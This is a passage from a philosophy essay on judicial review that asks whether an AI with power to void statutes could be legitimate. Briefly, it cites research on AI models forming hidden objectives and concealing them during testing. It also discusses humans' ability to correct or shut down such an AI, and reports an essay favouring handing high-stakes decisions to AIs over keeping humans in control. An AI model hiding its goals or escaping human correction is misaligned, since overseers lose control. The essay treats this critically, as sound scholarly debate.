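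Authority of this kind varies from person to person. Raz says that an expert in pharmacology may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, although most people are. In later work he also made an exception for decisions where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as choosing a spouse. Defenders of the participation claim could argue that this exception covers disputes about rights, but a vote on rights also decides for others.

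Waldron quotes Raz as saying that a society should naturally entrust fundamental rights to whichever procedure is likely to enforce them best, with the fewest adverse side effects. Raz thinks we can sometimes identify that procedure without agreeing on what rights people have. If legislators are pursuing the interests of their own group, for example, we have reason to distrust them whatever the right answer is. He admits that we can have reason to distrust courts too, since people unaffected by a decision may not try hard to find out what is just. Waldron adds that the pressures that distort legislatures have often distorted courts, as when the Supreme Court refused to protect Americans of Japanese descent from internment during the Second World War.

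Each person can use Raz's test to work out whose instructions she has reason to follow. The test is less helpful when citizens disagree about who meets it and have to live under the same laws. A citizen who believes the judges are wiser than she is has a reason to obey them, but her neighbour may sincerely believe the opposite. To defend a court's power over both, Raz has to show that the neighbour really would do better by obeying, and that this justifies forcing him to comply despite his reasonable doubts. Estlund would deny the second point.

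### Fallon on fairness and legitimacy

Fallon accepts that equal participation matters but denies that it settles whether a procedure is fair, because he thinks fairness depends on the procedure's purpose. Most people accept, for example, that one juror can block a conviction and that the Federal Reserve, which is independent of elected politicians, sets American interest rates. If judicial review protects rights, that purpose can make it fair too.

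Fallon makes a similar point about legitimacy, by which he means whatever gives citizens a moral reason to respect decisions they disagree with. One such reason is that everyone had an equal vote, and another is that the decision came from a process well designed to prevent violations of rights. A hereditary dictatorship would probably be illegitimate even if it respected most rights, so Fallon agrees that some democracy is necessary. But he judges the system of government as a whole. A country with a working legislature that makes most of the important decisions can give judges some undemocratic power and still be legitimate, perhaps more legitimate than if it gave them none.

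He also gives some weight to how a country adopted judicial review. If an earlier majority chose it, and citizens today regard that majority as partners in a shared political project, the choice gives the courts some democratic support. This support is limited because most citizens now living under judicial review never voted on it and cannot reverse it by an ordinary majority.

Fallon's comparison with the Federal Reserve has a similar weakness. Congress can change the Federal Reserve's powers by ordinary law, so the arrangement is closer to weak review than to strong review. Fallon sees no plausible objection to review that a majority can reverse or abolish. Waldron suspects that even then a court's prestige gives the side it supports an unfair advantage. Fallon answers that many acceptable rules make it harder for a majority to get its way, including requiring a second chamber.

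Fallon is more convincing about legitimacy than about fairness. A citizen who asks why her opinion counts for less than a judge's may accept that the court prevents serious injustice, and this may be a good reason to obey it, but it does not show that she had an equal say. His argument also requires that judicial review reduce violations of rights. He accepts that without outcome-related reasons for judicial review, Waldron's argument from fairness would win.

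### Courts as referees

Some process-related reasons favour courts. Kaufman and Runnels complain that Waldron treats defenders of judicial review as consequentialists, although leading defenders, including Dworkin, are known for rejecting consequentialism. *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* (Hickey 2022) examines the similar charge that these defenders put justice before legitimacy. Dworkin is an awkward example for Kaufman and Runnels because he did want to choose institutions by their results, but other writers defend courts on procedural grounds.

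The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges should protect the democratic process and leave most questions of value to elected legislators. He compared the judge to a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage, not when the wrong team scores. He thought courts should intervene when politicians restrict voting or speech to stay in power, and when prejudice denies a minority the consideration that others receive.

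Tennessee shows why the legislature may be unable to correct such faults itself. In the early 1960s the state still allocated legislative seats as it had in 1901, although much of its population had moved to the cities. Rural voters therefore had far more influence than urban ones, and the legislators who could have changed this owed their seats to the old districts. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could hear a complaint about the allocation. If a citizen of Nashville or Memphis had asked why these legislators should decide, the legislators could not truthfully have given Waldron's answer on behalf of legislatures.

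Waldron would reply that Tennessee fails his first assumption, so his argument does not apply to it. Fallon answers on Ely's behalf that a country with a healthy legislature can still want its constitution to create courts as protection in case the legislature deteriorates.

Ely has to show that judges can recognise a faulty process without making the same disputed moral judgments as everyone else. This is fairly easy when districts have very unequal populations, but harder with prejudice. Laws against burglary disadvantage burglars, but nobody concludes that the legislature is prejudiced against them. To treat a law against some other unpopular group differently, a judge needs a view about whether that group's conduct is wrong. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe made this objection soon after Ely's book appeared.

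The British ban on voting by prisoners raises the same problem. A judge would first have to decide whether convicted prisoners keep their claim to vote, even though the ban looks like a case for a referee because elected politicians decided who could vote against them. Even if Ely's argument succeeds, it supports only a limited power, which would not cover a dispute about compensation for land, for example.

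### The right to a hearing

Harel and Kahana argue in *The Easy Core Case for Judicial Review* that courts protect a right to a hearing. A person who believes a law violates her rights is entitled to state her complaint, receive a justification that addresses it, and have the decision reconsidered in good faith. They value this hearing whether or not it leads to better decisions, and they reject the usual defences of judicial review, which rely on its good consequences.

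In *The Right to Judicial Review*, Eylon and Harel accept that review would be justified even if it made the protection of rights worse. They also describe the hearing as a form of participation, so they see no conflict between judicial review and equal participation in democracy. On this view, Waldron has noticed only one of the ways in which a political system owes people a say, namely the vote, which gives each citizen an equal share in making a law for everyone. The system also owes a citizen a hearing, which makes officials answer to her about what the law does to her in particular.

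The Strasbourg judges ruled against Michael Hora but gave him reasons that addressed his own situation, whereas the House of Commons debated prisoners in general.

Harel and Kahana argue that legislators could honour the right by hearing complaints themselves only if they adopted the procedures of a court. It is harder to explain why the decision-maker must reconsider in good faith if accuracy does not matter. A judge who listened politely and then tossed a coin would have let the person speak, but few people would call this a proper hearing. If the coin toss is wrong because it ignores the person's reasons, part of the value of a hearing seems to come from the chance that good reasons will lead to the right result. Defenders of the right could answer that taking someone's reasons seriously shows her respect, even when it does not improve the decision.

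They also have to show that a hearing requires the power to override the legislature. Waldron agrees that citizens should have a way to draw attention to rights that legislators have overlooked, but he thinks this supports only weak review. A court could hear the complaint, publish its reasons and send the statute back to the legislature. Something like this happened with the British ban, which Parliament kept for general elections despite the Scottish ruling of 2007. Prisoners have had their hearing if reconsideration by Parliament is enough, but not if they were entitled to reconsideration by someone who had not already decided against them and who could change the result.

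## Checking which of these claims hold against a machine

Philosophers developed most of these claims with human rulers in mind, and some depend on the ruler being human. Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI. By AI epistocracy he means rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, "individually or collectively". "Collectively" matters because, under the jury theorem, a legislature can be more accurate than any of its members, so the AI must also be more accurate than the legislature as a whole. A reviewing AI would have less power than Donahue's ruler, since it could only void statutes, but it would fit his description on questions of rights.

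The objections to epistocracy find fault with different things, including unequal votes, social rank and doubtful expertise, so each needs a separate check.

### Votes, rank and expertise

Waldron's losing citizen asked why five judges should defeat four when judges represent nobody. Her question doesn't apply to a single AI reviewer, because nobody votes in the review. This difference matters for one of Kenneth May's conditions for fair voting, that exchanging ballots between voters never changes the result. If we count a judge's ruling as her ballot, judicial review breaks this condition, because exchanging her ruling with a bus driver's opinion could decide whether a statute survives. An AI's override satisfies it because no citizen's ballot counts more than another's.

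But the override breaks May's other two conditions. The result would stay the same if every voter changed sides, and a voter who broke a tie would not decide anything. Citizens are equal under the AI only because none of their votes counts once it has ruled. Similarly, a town that bars women from its park could end the discrimination by closing the park to everyone, but then nobody could use it. The participation claim demands a share in deciding, so it isn't met by denying that share to all citizens equally.

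The citizen also asked why these people should decide. Defenders of a court can at least answer that an elected president nominated the judges. Unless citizens had some part in setting up the AI, its defenders can answer only that it is more accurate, which is an outcome-related reason.

Replacing judges with an AI also removes part of the insult that Waldron saw in judicial review. When nine lawyers overrule a citizen, she learns that the constitution gives more weight to some of her fellow citizens' judgment than to hers, whereas an AI reviewer ranks no citizen above another. However, Waldron also argued that people whom we respect as holders of rights are fit to help settle what those rights are, and this argument applies whether judges or an AI take the decision away from them.

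Kolodny's argument about social hierarchy is weaker against an AI than against a court. It was already doubtful that nine judges make everyone else their social inferiors, and an AI has no social rank at all. Christiano's argument is also weaker, because it relies partly on the tendency of powerful people to favour people like themselves, and an AI has no class or salary to protect. But the models that Patel and colleagues tested still gave answers closer to those of some social groups than others, so a citizen could reasonably suspect an AI of the same partiality even without believing that it has interests.

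Estlund's objection to extra votes for graduates changes in a similar way. Gibbons writes in *Are there demographic objections to democracy* that critics of epistocracy worry that politically knowledgeable people may have other attributes that spoil their judgment. An AI belongs to no demographic group, but it could know a great deal and still have a hidden bias. Donahue's definition excludes an AI whose bias outweighs its knowledge, because that AI would not be more likely to decide correctly.

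Estlund, though, holds that being right does not entitle experts to rule people who can reasonably dispute their expertise, according to *Estlund on Epistocracy*. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* accepts a similar condition for AI. It argues that it would be hard to justify not using AI to distribute the benefits and burdens of social life, as long as everyone affected has good reason to accept its outputs. Because there is no independent set of correct answers about disputed rights to check an AI against, many people could reasonably dispute its accuracy even if it was accurate. Estlund's objection therefore still applies to an AI, although it no longer concerns the rulers' social background.

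### Freedom from officials' discretion

Some philosophers go further and argue that replacing officials with machines improves the procedure itself. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) starts from Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree, or dominated, when someone else can interfere with her choices intentionally and arbitrarily. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never interferes, because he could.

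Laws reduce domination by controlling what officials may do, but the people who apply the laws still have some discretion. Pettit accepts this discretion if citizens can contest the decisions, have good grounds to trust the official, have equal influence over the laws, and can all accept the reasons behind them. Sparks and Jayaram think discretion can dominate people even then. Their example is the rule that police may search someone on "reasonable suspicion". The rule is vague, so courts often defer to the officer, which leaves the person searched dependent on the officer's will.

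They argue that automation would reduce domination for several reasons. An automated system has no will or intentions, so it cannot dominate anyone in Pettit's sense. It applies the same rule to everyone, so people can plan their lives around it. Nobody has to flatter the system or worry about its mood. Finally, they say it removes a social hierarchy between officials and the people subject to their decisions, without adding a new one.

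Sparks and Jayaram write about administering, enforcing and adjudicating laws, which is a different job from reviewing statutes. A red-light camera applies a rule that somebody else has written, but a reviewing AI has to decide what counts as cruel punishment or equal protection, which no rule settles in advance. Predictability is therefore a weak argument for AI review, particularly since models still reverse some of their decisions if the parties appear in a different order.

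The argument that an AI has no will applies more directly, but only as long as the AI in fact has no will. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reviews AI safety research, including work on how a trained model could develop its own objectives and hide them during testing. An AI that judged rights better than any legislature might be much more like an agent than a traffic camera is. If so, the argument would weaken as the AI became more capable.

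People can also be dominated without anyone willing it. Sparks and Jayaram discuss an example from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, in which a mugger waits in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as well as women, but the authorities would punish him only for attacking a man. In Gädeke's view, the unequal standing that laws create dominates women whether or not a mugger is there. Similarly, a reviewing AI that consistently gave too little weight to prisoners' claims would lower their standing without intending anything.

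### The people behind the machine

The most obvious reply to the claim that an AI has no superiors or inferiors is that people train it, write its instructions, update it and can switch it off. If these people decide how it will rule, citizens are subject to their will, and all the objections to unequal power apply again.

Sparks and Jayaram answer that laws can also be tools of powerful people, but are still better than direct personal rule. They quote Frank Lovett, another republican philosopher, who points out that once a powerful group has published its rules, everyone else knows what to expect and no longer needs to curry favour. Likewise, someone who gives an AI general instructions has less control over particular people than an official who decides each case.

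This answer works only if the makers cannot revise the AI after seeing how it rules. If they can retrain it because they dislike a decision, they have the same case-by-case discretion as the official. So the timing of updates matters as much as their content. If only a model completed before Parliament passed a statute could review that statute, the makers would have less control than if they could update the model at any time.

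Whoever updates the AI would hold great power, even if they meant well. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, shows how software concentrates control with the example of COMPAS, an algorithm that informs decisions in the United States about detaining people before trial. Previously, nobody could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The chief executive of Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, could do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

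A reviewing AI would concentrate power even more. In the invented example of 840 statutes, an update that changed 2% of the AI's verdicts would change the status of about 17 at once. An American president who wanted the same effect through the Supreme Court would have to wait for justices to leave, persuade the Senate to confirm their replacements, and then wait for suitable cases.

Switching the AI off is a less obvious way to control it, and it lets every later statute stand. If a company holds the switch, it can threaten to withdraw the protection of rights from a whole country. If an ordinary parliamentary majority holds it, the majority can escape any override it strongly dislikes, so the AI's review is no longer really strong review. Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must be able to overrule or dissolve such an authority using only the abilities they already have. An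 AI that nobody could switch off would have no human superior, but few people would consider that an improvement.

### Company, government or public procedure

How serious a problem an AI's makers pose depends on who they are. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The algorithm just carries out the bankers' will, because citizens did not choose the bank's officials, customers cannot contest the decisions, and the decisions rest on reasons that not everyone could accept.

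A reviewing AI that a company built and controlled would have much the same faults. The company might also keep the AI's workings secret. Lazar notes that OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data or its number of parameters, the internal values that store what a model has learned. If Waldron's citizen asked why the company's engineers should shape decisions about her rights, the company could say only that it had won the contract. In many countries the company would also be foreign, so MPs' complaint about the Strasbourg court would apply to it.

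Sparks and Jayaram think an automated system can avoid these faults if the people's representatives set it up, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A government that built the AI could meet the first condition. This would be fairly reassuring if the AI issued parking fines, but when it reviews legislation, the majority that passes the statutes would also design the system that reviews them. That majority could tell the AI to read the right to vote narrowly, and so protect its own seats as the Tennessee legislators did. An independent board could run the AI instead, but then citizens would be subject to a small group of unelected people, as they are under judicial review.

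The condition that citizens can contest decisions is hard to combine with strong review, whoever builds the AI. Sparks and Jayaram would allow appeals to a human authority or to another automated system. They admit that an appeal to a human reintroduces discretion. An appeal to another AI gives the final decision to a different machine, whose makers raise the same problem.

A public procedure would give citizens more control over the AI's values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish the technical problem of making an AI follow certain principles from the normative problem of choosing them. They argue that methods such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, which people sometimes describe as democratic, address only the technical problem, since either experts or the public could decide what to train into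 the model.

According to Steingrüber and Baum, choosing the principles means identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong they are, and combining them into a verdict. For the ban on voting by prisoners, a citizens' assembly could identify punishment, respect for the law and equal citizenship as relevant. Experts could then suggest reasons the assembly had missed, and citizens could vote on how much each reason should count. Nobody can prove which principles are correct, but giving everyone affected a say in choosing them might provide a political justification instead. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public would be enough alone, so they suggest combining the two, with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

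A public procedure gives the best available answer to "why these people?", but it could make the AI less accurate. The more closely the AI follows the public's moral judgments, the more of the public's mistakes it will share, like the hypothetical AI that had the legislature's blind spots. If the AI departs from those judgments to be more accurate, citizens can no longer say that they chose the principles behind its rulings. A one-time procedure also binds later citizens who took no part in it, as an old bill of rights does.

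### A people's own moral achievements

Donahue sets aside the popular objections and offers one that he thinks applies to every form of epistocracy, including rule by an AI. His Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that epistocracy does not give a people, as opposed to individuals, adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.

The abolition of the British slave trade illustrates what he may have in mind. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 after a long campaign of mass petitions. If an AI had voided the laws that supported the trade twenty years earlier, many people would have escaped enslavement. But the British public would not have argued its way to the decision, and could not have counted it as its own achievement.

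The example also shows a problem with the objection. The British public's achievement would have meant twenty more years of the trade for enslaved people. It seems wrong to ask victims to wait so that the people wronging them can improve their moral record. The objection is more persuasive when the wrong is small, or when its victims are part of the public that is working out what to do.

Donahue's objection values moral achievement, whereas Waldron thinks a citizen's equal say matters even when the majority gets the answer wrong. A wrong answer is not a moral achievement, so Donahue's objection gives a people reason to decide for itself only if that people has some prospect of deciding well. The objection is therefore not purely process-based.

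A people would also still have plenty to achieve if an AI could void statutes. Legislators could still recognise many bad bills without help, and they would have to write every good law themselves. Having the AI as a safeguard would not make these achievements any less theirs. But it could also make them careless, and if they stopped checking bills because they relied on the AI, it would be making the moral judgments for them.

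### Explanations that citizens can assess

Lazar argues that good results would not be enough to justify governing people through opaque AI systems. Power over others is in tension with individual liberty, equality and collective self-determination, even when its holders have justified aims. He therefore thinks governing power must meet a publicity requirement, which means that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. They can do this only if the powerful explain their decisions.

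Whether an explanation is adequate depends on what its audience wants to do with it and what they can understand. In Lazar's example, someone who wants to copy a Lego model of Hogwarts needs instructions for building it. A citizen wants to know whether a reviewing AI had good grounds for voiding a statute and whether anyone has tampered with it, not how to build one.

Lazar identifies three sources of opacity. The easiest to address is secrecy, which a law could forbid by requiring the makers to publish the AI's instructions, training data and updates. Complexity is harder, because a ruling may depend on the training data, several kinds of later training and the software around the model, and no single person may understand how these fit together. The hardest problem is that the patterns a model learns can be too intricate for anyone to follow. Rost reports that researchers can now examine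 the internal workings of commercial models, but says that their methods identify individual features and do not explain decisions.

Lazar's requirement is especially demanding when an AI's authority depends on its accuracy. Legislators can cite their election, and ordinary citizens can observe the voting and count the ballots. To check the AI's authority, citizens would have to judge whether it is accurate about disputed rights, and even experts have no agreed way to do this. A complete account of how the AI reached its ruling would not solve this problem.

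Supporters of AI judges often reply that human minds are opaque too. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, improves this reply. People who demand explanations from AI usually want what she calls an aligned explanation, one that gives the reasons that produced the decision. She argues that even honest, well-behaved judges often do not give one, because they are sometimes unsure what they ought to do. If they respond rationally to this normative uncertainty, their opinions will not fully match their reasoning.

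Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a statute violates rights, and that wrongly upholding it would be four times as bad as wrongly striking it down. The expected harm is 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, if she upholds it and 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, if she strikes it down. She should strike it down even though she thinks it probably violates no right. If she then argues in her opinion, in the usual way, that the statute does violate a right, she leaves out the reasoning that decided the case.

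Cox concludes that the demand for explanations does not favour human judges over machines. This supports replacing a court with an AI more than it supports letting an AI override a legislature. Legislators also vote for mixed or uncertain reasons, but their authority comes mainly from election, so it depends much less on an exact account of their reasoning. If Lazar is right, a failing that judges share with machines is a reason to worry about both.

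### Rulers we cannot understand

Rost argues that theories of government have assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow a public justification to accept it, and they must recognise that a decision is arbitrary to contest it as such. Even Raz's theory of authority, under which people need not follow an expert's reasoning, requires them to be able to assess the expert's record.

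He tests this claim on an imagined superintelligent AI with limited powers to govern, using six requirements:

- legitimacy
- accountability
- the ability of humans to correct or shut down the AI
- freedom from domination
- limits on its scope
- resilience under stress

Rost finds structural failures on four of the six. He thinks better institutions could solve the problems of scope and resilience. Two other problems would require new political theory: citizens could not understand the AI's justifications, and they would be permanently less capable than the authority they were contesting.

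He also finds that normally independent safeguards would fail together. If a central bank performs badly, a legislature can usually question its officials, assess its results and change its powers. With a superintelligent AI, all these checks would depend on the same human ability to understand what the AI was doing, and the AI would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it.

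Sparks and Jayaram say that an automated system cannot dominate people because it is not an agent. Rost reaches the opposite conclusion because he treats his imagined AI as an agent. Even a perfectly benevolent one, he argues, would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions, just as a kind master dominates a slave. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that citizens, who normally authorise their rulers on conditions, will defer to an AI unconditionally once they regard its judgment as superintelligent, because nobody will seem qualified to resist it.

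These arguments apply to a reviewing AI only if its accuracy comes from reasoning that people cannot follow. It might instead be more accurate because it reads all the evidence, never gets tired and does not have to win elections. A careful person could then check its reasoning on any one statute, even if nobody had time to check all 840. Rost's problems would be much less serious for this AI.

The power to override is less useful if people can follow the AI's reasoning, because an AI with good arguments could often persuade the legislature to repeal a bad statute. Overrides would matter mainly when legislators understood the argument but had an interest in ignoring it, or were too prejudiced to accept it. If nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, persuasion will not work and the power to override will make more difference, but citizens will have little way to tell a correct override from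 a mistaken one.

### A hearing before a machine

The process-related reasons that favour review need checking too. Harel and Kahana, for example, defend a right to a hearing that includes a justification addressed to the complainant and reconsideration in good faith.

An AI could do some of this better than a court. It could read a separate complaint from each of the roughly 48,000 prisoners affected by the British ban and answer each one in plain language, without requiring a lawyer. Pettit's theory gives some support to this kind of review, because he thinks individuals need a way to contest public decisions so that the majority does not dominate them.

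Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI cannot justify its rulings at all, even if they match those of a good human judge word for word. He imagines a Martian who predicts what the judge would write from the movements of physical particles, and a "syntax monster" that predicts it from patterns in earlier texts. Both announce that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe particles and the monster can only describe patterns in texts, neither of which explains why he ought to pay.

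Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks any AI that relies on statistical correlations has the same defect. The defect would not matter in an economist's market forecast, which also relies on correlations and causes, but a judge's ruling has to offer reasons that at least attempt to justify it. He limits the argument to technology that roughly continues the development of existing data-driven systems.

The argument is strongest against an AI that predicts what judges would say, because accuracy of that kind could not justify an override. It is less clear that the argument applies to every AI that learns from data. A system that works by correlation at one level may still respond to reasons at another, just as a judge may have reasons even though her brain can be described in physical terms. A complainant can test whether a good argument changes the ruling and a bad one does not. Current models do not clearly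 pass this test. Some give way to counterarguments far more often than others, and nobody knows which of them are changing their decisions for good reasons.

A complainant's own impression of fairness also would not show whether the right Harel and Kahana describe had been violated. It would be violated if nobody had seriously considered her argument, even if she felt that she had received a fair hearing.

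Sparks and Jayaram raise another doubt about their own case for automation. They suggest that freedom and equality may require good relationships with those in power, as well as the absence of bad ones. On this view, when a prisoner explains himself to a judge, another person answers to him as an equal. An AI could consider the same argument and reach a better decision without giving him that relationship.

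### Deciding what a better decision is

Cox also criticises supporters of machines, who often say that people have a right to a better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine. She replies that this assumes we know what "better" means. The people who design a machine face normative uncertainty just as judges do, and they would face it even if they knew all the facts, agreed with one another and could make the machine do exactly what they wanted.

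Building a machine usually requires somebody to fix its objectives in advance. Cox argues that it is a mistake for designers who are unsure to just pick the objective they think best, because doing so ignores the stakes and can lead to choices that are worse on one view without being better on any other.

Suppose designers think it 60% likely that convicted prisoners lose their claim to vote, and build only that view into the AI. It will uphold a voting ban even on someone serving two weeks, however serious the wrong would be if prisoners in fact keep their claim. Now suppose the AI has to choose between two rules for prisoners on temporary release. Both rules are equally good on the built-in view, but one is much worse on the other view. The AI has no reason to avoid the worse rule, although choosing the alternative would be no worse on either view.

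The proposal to give an AI the power of review assumes that the AI is accurate about rights, so Cox's argument does not refute it directly. But anyone who tried to build such an AI would have to deal with the problem she raises. One option is an AI that remains uncertain and keeps examining moral arguments. An essay from Forethought recommends something like this, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on philosophical questions and whose values change as a result. It argues that this would be better than locking in current values or keeping humans in control.

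Such an AI might avoid the mistakes that come from fixing its objectives too early. But even if citizens had approved its original principles through a public procedure, that approval would not cover the principles it reached later. To decide whether the change was an improvement or a malfunction, they would have to understand the arguments that led to it.

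## Weighing accuracy against the claim to decide

A legislator voting on the proposal has outcome-based reasons to support it, because an accurate AI would correct more mistakes about rights than it made. There are also process-based reasons to oppose it, because citizens would lose part of their say.

Waldron offers little help in weighing accuracy against the claim to decide. He compares the problem to shopping for the fastest car at the lowest price, which amounts to admitting that the conflict would be hard if outcome-based and process-based reasons pulled in opposite directions. He avoids that conflict by denying that courts clearly judge rights better than legislatures, but the same answer isn't available for an AI that is assumed to judge them better.

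### Four ways to combine the reasons

Philosophers have held, or come close to, four views of how the two kinds of reason combine:

1. The no-conflict view: when an override is correct, citizens lose nothing that they were entitled to.
2. The single-scale view: both kinds of reason have weight, and the heavier side wins in each case.
3. The threshold view: the citizens' claim to decide prevails until an injustice is serious enough, and then gives way.
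4. The participation-first view: results matter, but never enough to justify overriding a fair vote.

Dworkin held the no-conflict view about statutes that breach the conditions of democracy. Alon Harel gave a different argument for it in 2003, which Brettschneider describes in *Balancing Procedures and Outcomes Within Democratic Theory*. Harel argued that a court enforcing democratic values makes citizens live up to their own deepest convictions, so in a sense they take part in the override. Brettschneider replies that this confuses the values citizens ought to accept with those they do accept. Some people reject equality, so a court that protects it overrules them.

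Brettschneider himself holds the single-scale view. Fallon (2008) comes close to it, because he thinks better protection of rights can make up for some loss of democratic control.

Waldron comes close to the threshold view. Doherty and Pevnick's *In Defense of Judicial Review* quotes a passage in which he allows that corrupt politics, a dysfunctional legislature or a legacy of racism can make the drawbacks of judicial review worth accepting "for the time being". But his threshold concerns the condition of a whole society rather than the gravity of a single statute. Christiano's claim that majorities have no authority to take away votes or basic liberties is closer to a threshold for statutes.

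Brettschneider suggests that one could also read Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* as putting participation first, rather than weighing it against accuracy on a single scale. The two readings are compatible if participation comes first in a society that meets Waldron's four assumptions and can be outweighed in one that does not. But Waldron's later remark that clear superiority in judging rights would weigh "very heavily indeed" fits the single-scale reading better.

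Arneson belongs under none of the four, because he gives participation no weight apart from its results and so has nothing to combine.

### The judge who has to choose

Brettschneider imagines a judge called Margaret, who must decide whether to strike down the result of a national plebiscite and wants only to make the most democratic decision. One colleague, Justice Process, tells her that the people have spoken. Another, Justice Results, asks only whether the outcome offends democratic values. Brettschneider objects that both know their answer before they have looked at the case. He thinks Margaret should ask how much each decision would damage the values that justify democracy, which he lists as equality, autonomy, and reciprocity. Reciprocity here means that citizens argue with one another as free and equal people.

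He returns to the flag-burning case to show that a vote has weight even when the majority is wrong. If the citizens of Texas had protected flag burning themselves in a plebiscite, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court, the right would have been no better protected, but they would have used their power to rule and endorsed the value behind it. That endorsement is missing when a court secures the right for them, which gives a fairly concrete idea of what is lost even when an override is correct.

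Brettschneider uses the same reasoning against the participation-first view. Anyone who admits that outcomes have some weight needs a further argument for why they can never have enough to justify overriding a vote. He also argues that anyone who grants that procedures have weight needs a further argument for overriding every vote with a bad outcome.

His approach leaves the weighing to Margaret, whose own power is at issue. A reviewing AI in her place would have to judge both whether the statute violates a right and how much the citizens' say is worth. It could be very good at the first and poor at the second.

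Brettschneider thinks presumptions can make the weighing manageable. American courts presume that an ordinary statute is valid if it has a rational purpose. When a statute violates a basic right, they presume it is invalid unless the government shows a compelling interest. In practice, these presumptions bring the single-scale view close to the threshold view.

### Who has to prove what

Doherty and Pevnick argue that critics cannot reject judicial review just by showing that it is undemocratic. Critics who care about individual rights must also show that the procedural harm outweighs the improvement in outcomes.

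Doherty and Pevnick think the gain is real and comes from judges' incentives rather than any special wisdom. In an American study from the 1980s, about 90% of people professed a commitment to free speech whatever the speaker's views, but support falls when pollsters name an unpopular group. In the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, only 43% would let an anti-American Muslim give a public speech. A study of three decades of ballot measures found that voters approved over three-quarters of those restricting civil rights, but only a third of all substantive measures. Legislators who want re-election have reason to go along with such opinions, while judges with life terms do not. An AI doesn't need votes either, though whoever controls it may.

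The same evidence bears on Waldron's exception for damaged societies. Doherty and Pevnick say that democracies normally have a fragile commitment to rights, and that it is a mistake to design institutions for a healthier society than any we know. If they are right, most countries already fall under Waldron's exception.

They also argue that critics of judicial review who support representative government already give up some procedural equality for better laws. The usual reasons for letting a majority of legislators decide, instead of a majority of the people, are that legislators have more time and expertise and can deliberate better. Those reasons are outcome-related, so these critics cannot object to judicial review merely because it makes the same trade.

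This shows that trades are permissible, but not that this one is. Voters can remove their representatives at the next election. Doherty and Pevnick reply that a country could elect its judges for life, and that any remaining objection would be about the quality of the judges' decisions. That seems wrong, because someone who was ten when a judge won office might live under her rulings for 30 years without ever having a vote on her, and could complain of this even if every ruling was excellent. A single referendum to install an AI would have the same fault.

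Nobody can precisely measure either accuracy or the claim to decide, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Doherty and Pevnick place it on the critics. But there is a good case for placing it on a proposal's supporters when the proposal would remove a power that an ordinary majority could not recover.

### A price for each override

The example of 840 statutes shows how large the loss of participation would have to be to outweigh the accurate AI's benefit. That AI makes 44.7 overrides, which prevent 28.5 violations and wrongly strike down 16.2 good statutes. If both kinds of error are equally bad, its net gain is 28.5 − 16.2, or 12.3.

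Citizens also lose their say each time the AI overrides the legislature. We call this loss *d* and measure it in units of one overenforcement. To avoid counting anything twice, we count only the loss of a good law as the harm of an overenforcement.

If every override takes away the citizens' say, as Waldron and Brettschneider believe, the total harm from this is 44.7 × *d*. The overrides are then worthwhile only if *d* is below 12.3 ÷ 44.7, or about 0.28. At that limit, between three and four losses of the citizens' say are as bad as losing one good law. If only mistaken overrides take away the citizens' say, the total harm is 16.2 × *d*, and the overrides are worthwhile if *d* is below 12.3 ÷ 16.2, or about 0.76.

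In general, let *V* be the number of violations prevented, *M* the number of mistaken overrides, and *w*, as before, the weight of one underenforcement. The overrides pay if

*d* < (*wV* − *M*) / (*V* + *M*), when every override costs participation

*d* < (*wV* − *M*) / *M*, when only mistaken overrides do

| Value of *w* | Limit on *d* if every override costs participation | Limit on *d* if only mistaken overrides do |
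|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The court in the example does much worse. If every override reduces participation, the court's overrides are worthwhile only if *d* is below 0.24, even with *w* at five. Under the same assumptions, the accurate AI's limit is 2.8, about twelve times as high.

Dworkin thought a legislature's uncorrected mistakes about democracy do as much harm as a reviewer's, so the right-hand column does not quite represent him. On his view, *d* applies to every mistake that stands, whoever made it. The legislature alone leaves 30 mistakes and the AI leaves 17.7, so the AI does better whatever the value of *d*. The limit of 0.76 is for someone who agrees with Dworkin that correct overrides do no harm, but thinks a mistake harms participation only when an outsider imposes it.

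### A perfect AI

Suppose the AI never makes a mistake, so it voids all 30 bad statutes and no good ones. If only mistaken overrides reduce participation, then none of its overrides do, and the conflict disappears.

If every override deprives citizens of a say, the conflict remains even with a perfect AI. Each of its 30 overrides prevents one violation and causes one such loss, so the overrides are worthwhile only if *d* is below *w*. If both errors are equally bad, perfecting the AI raises the limit on *d* from 0.28 to 1, the highest it can go. Someone who thinks that losing a say on a question of rights is worse than a typical violation should reject even this AI.

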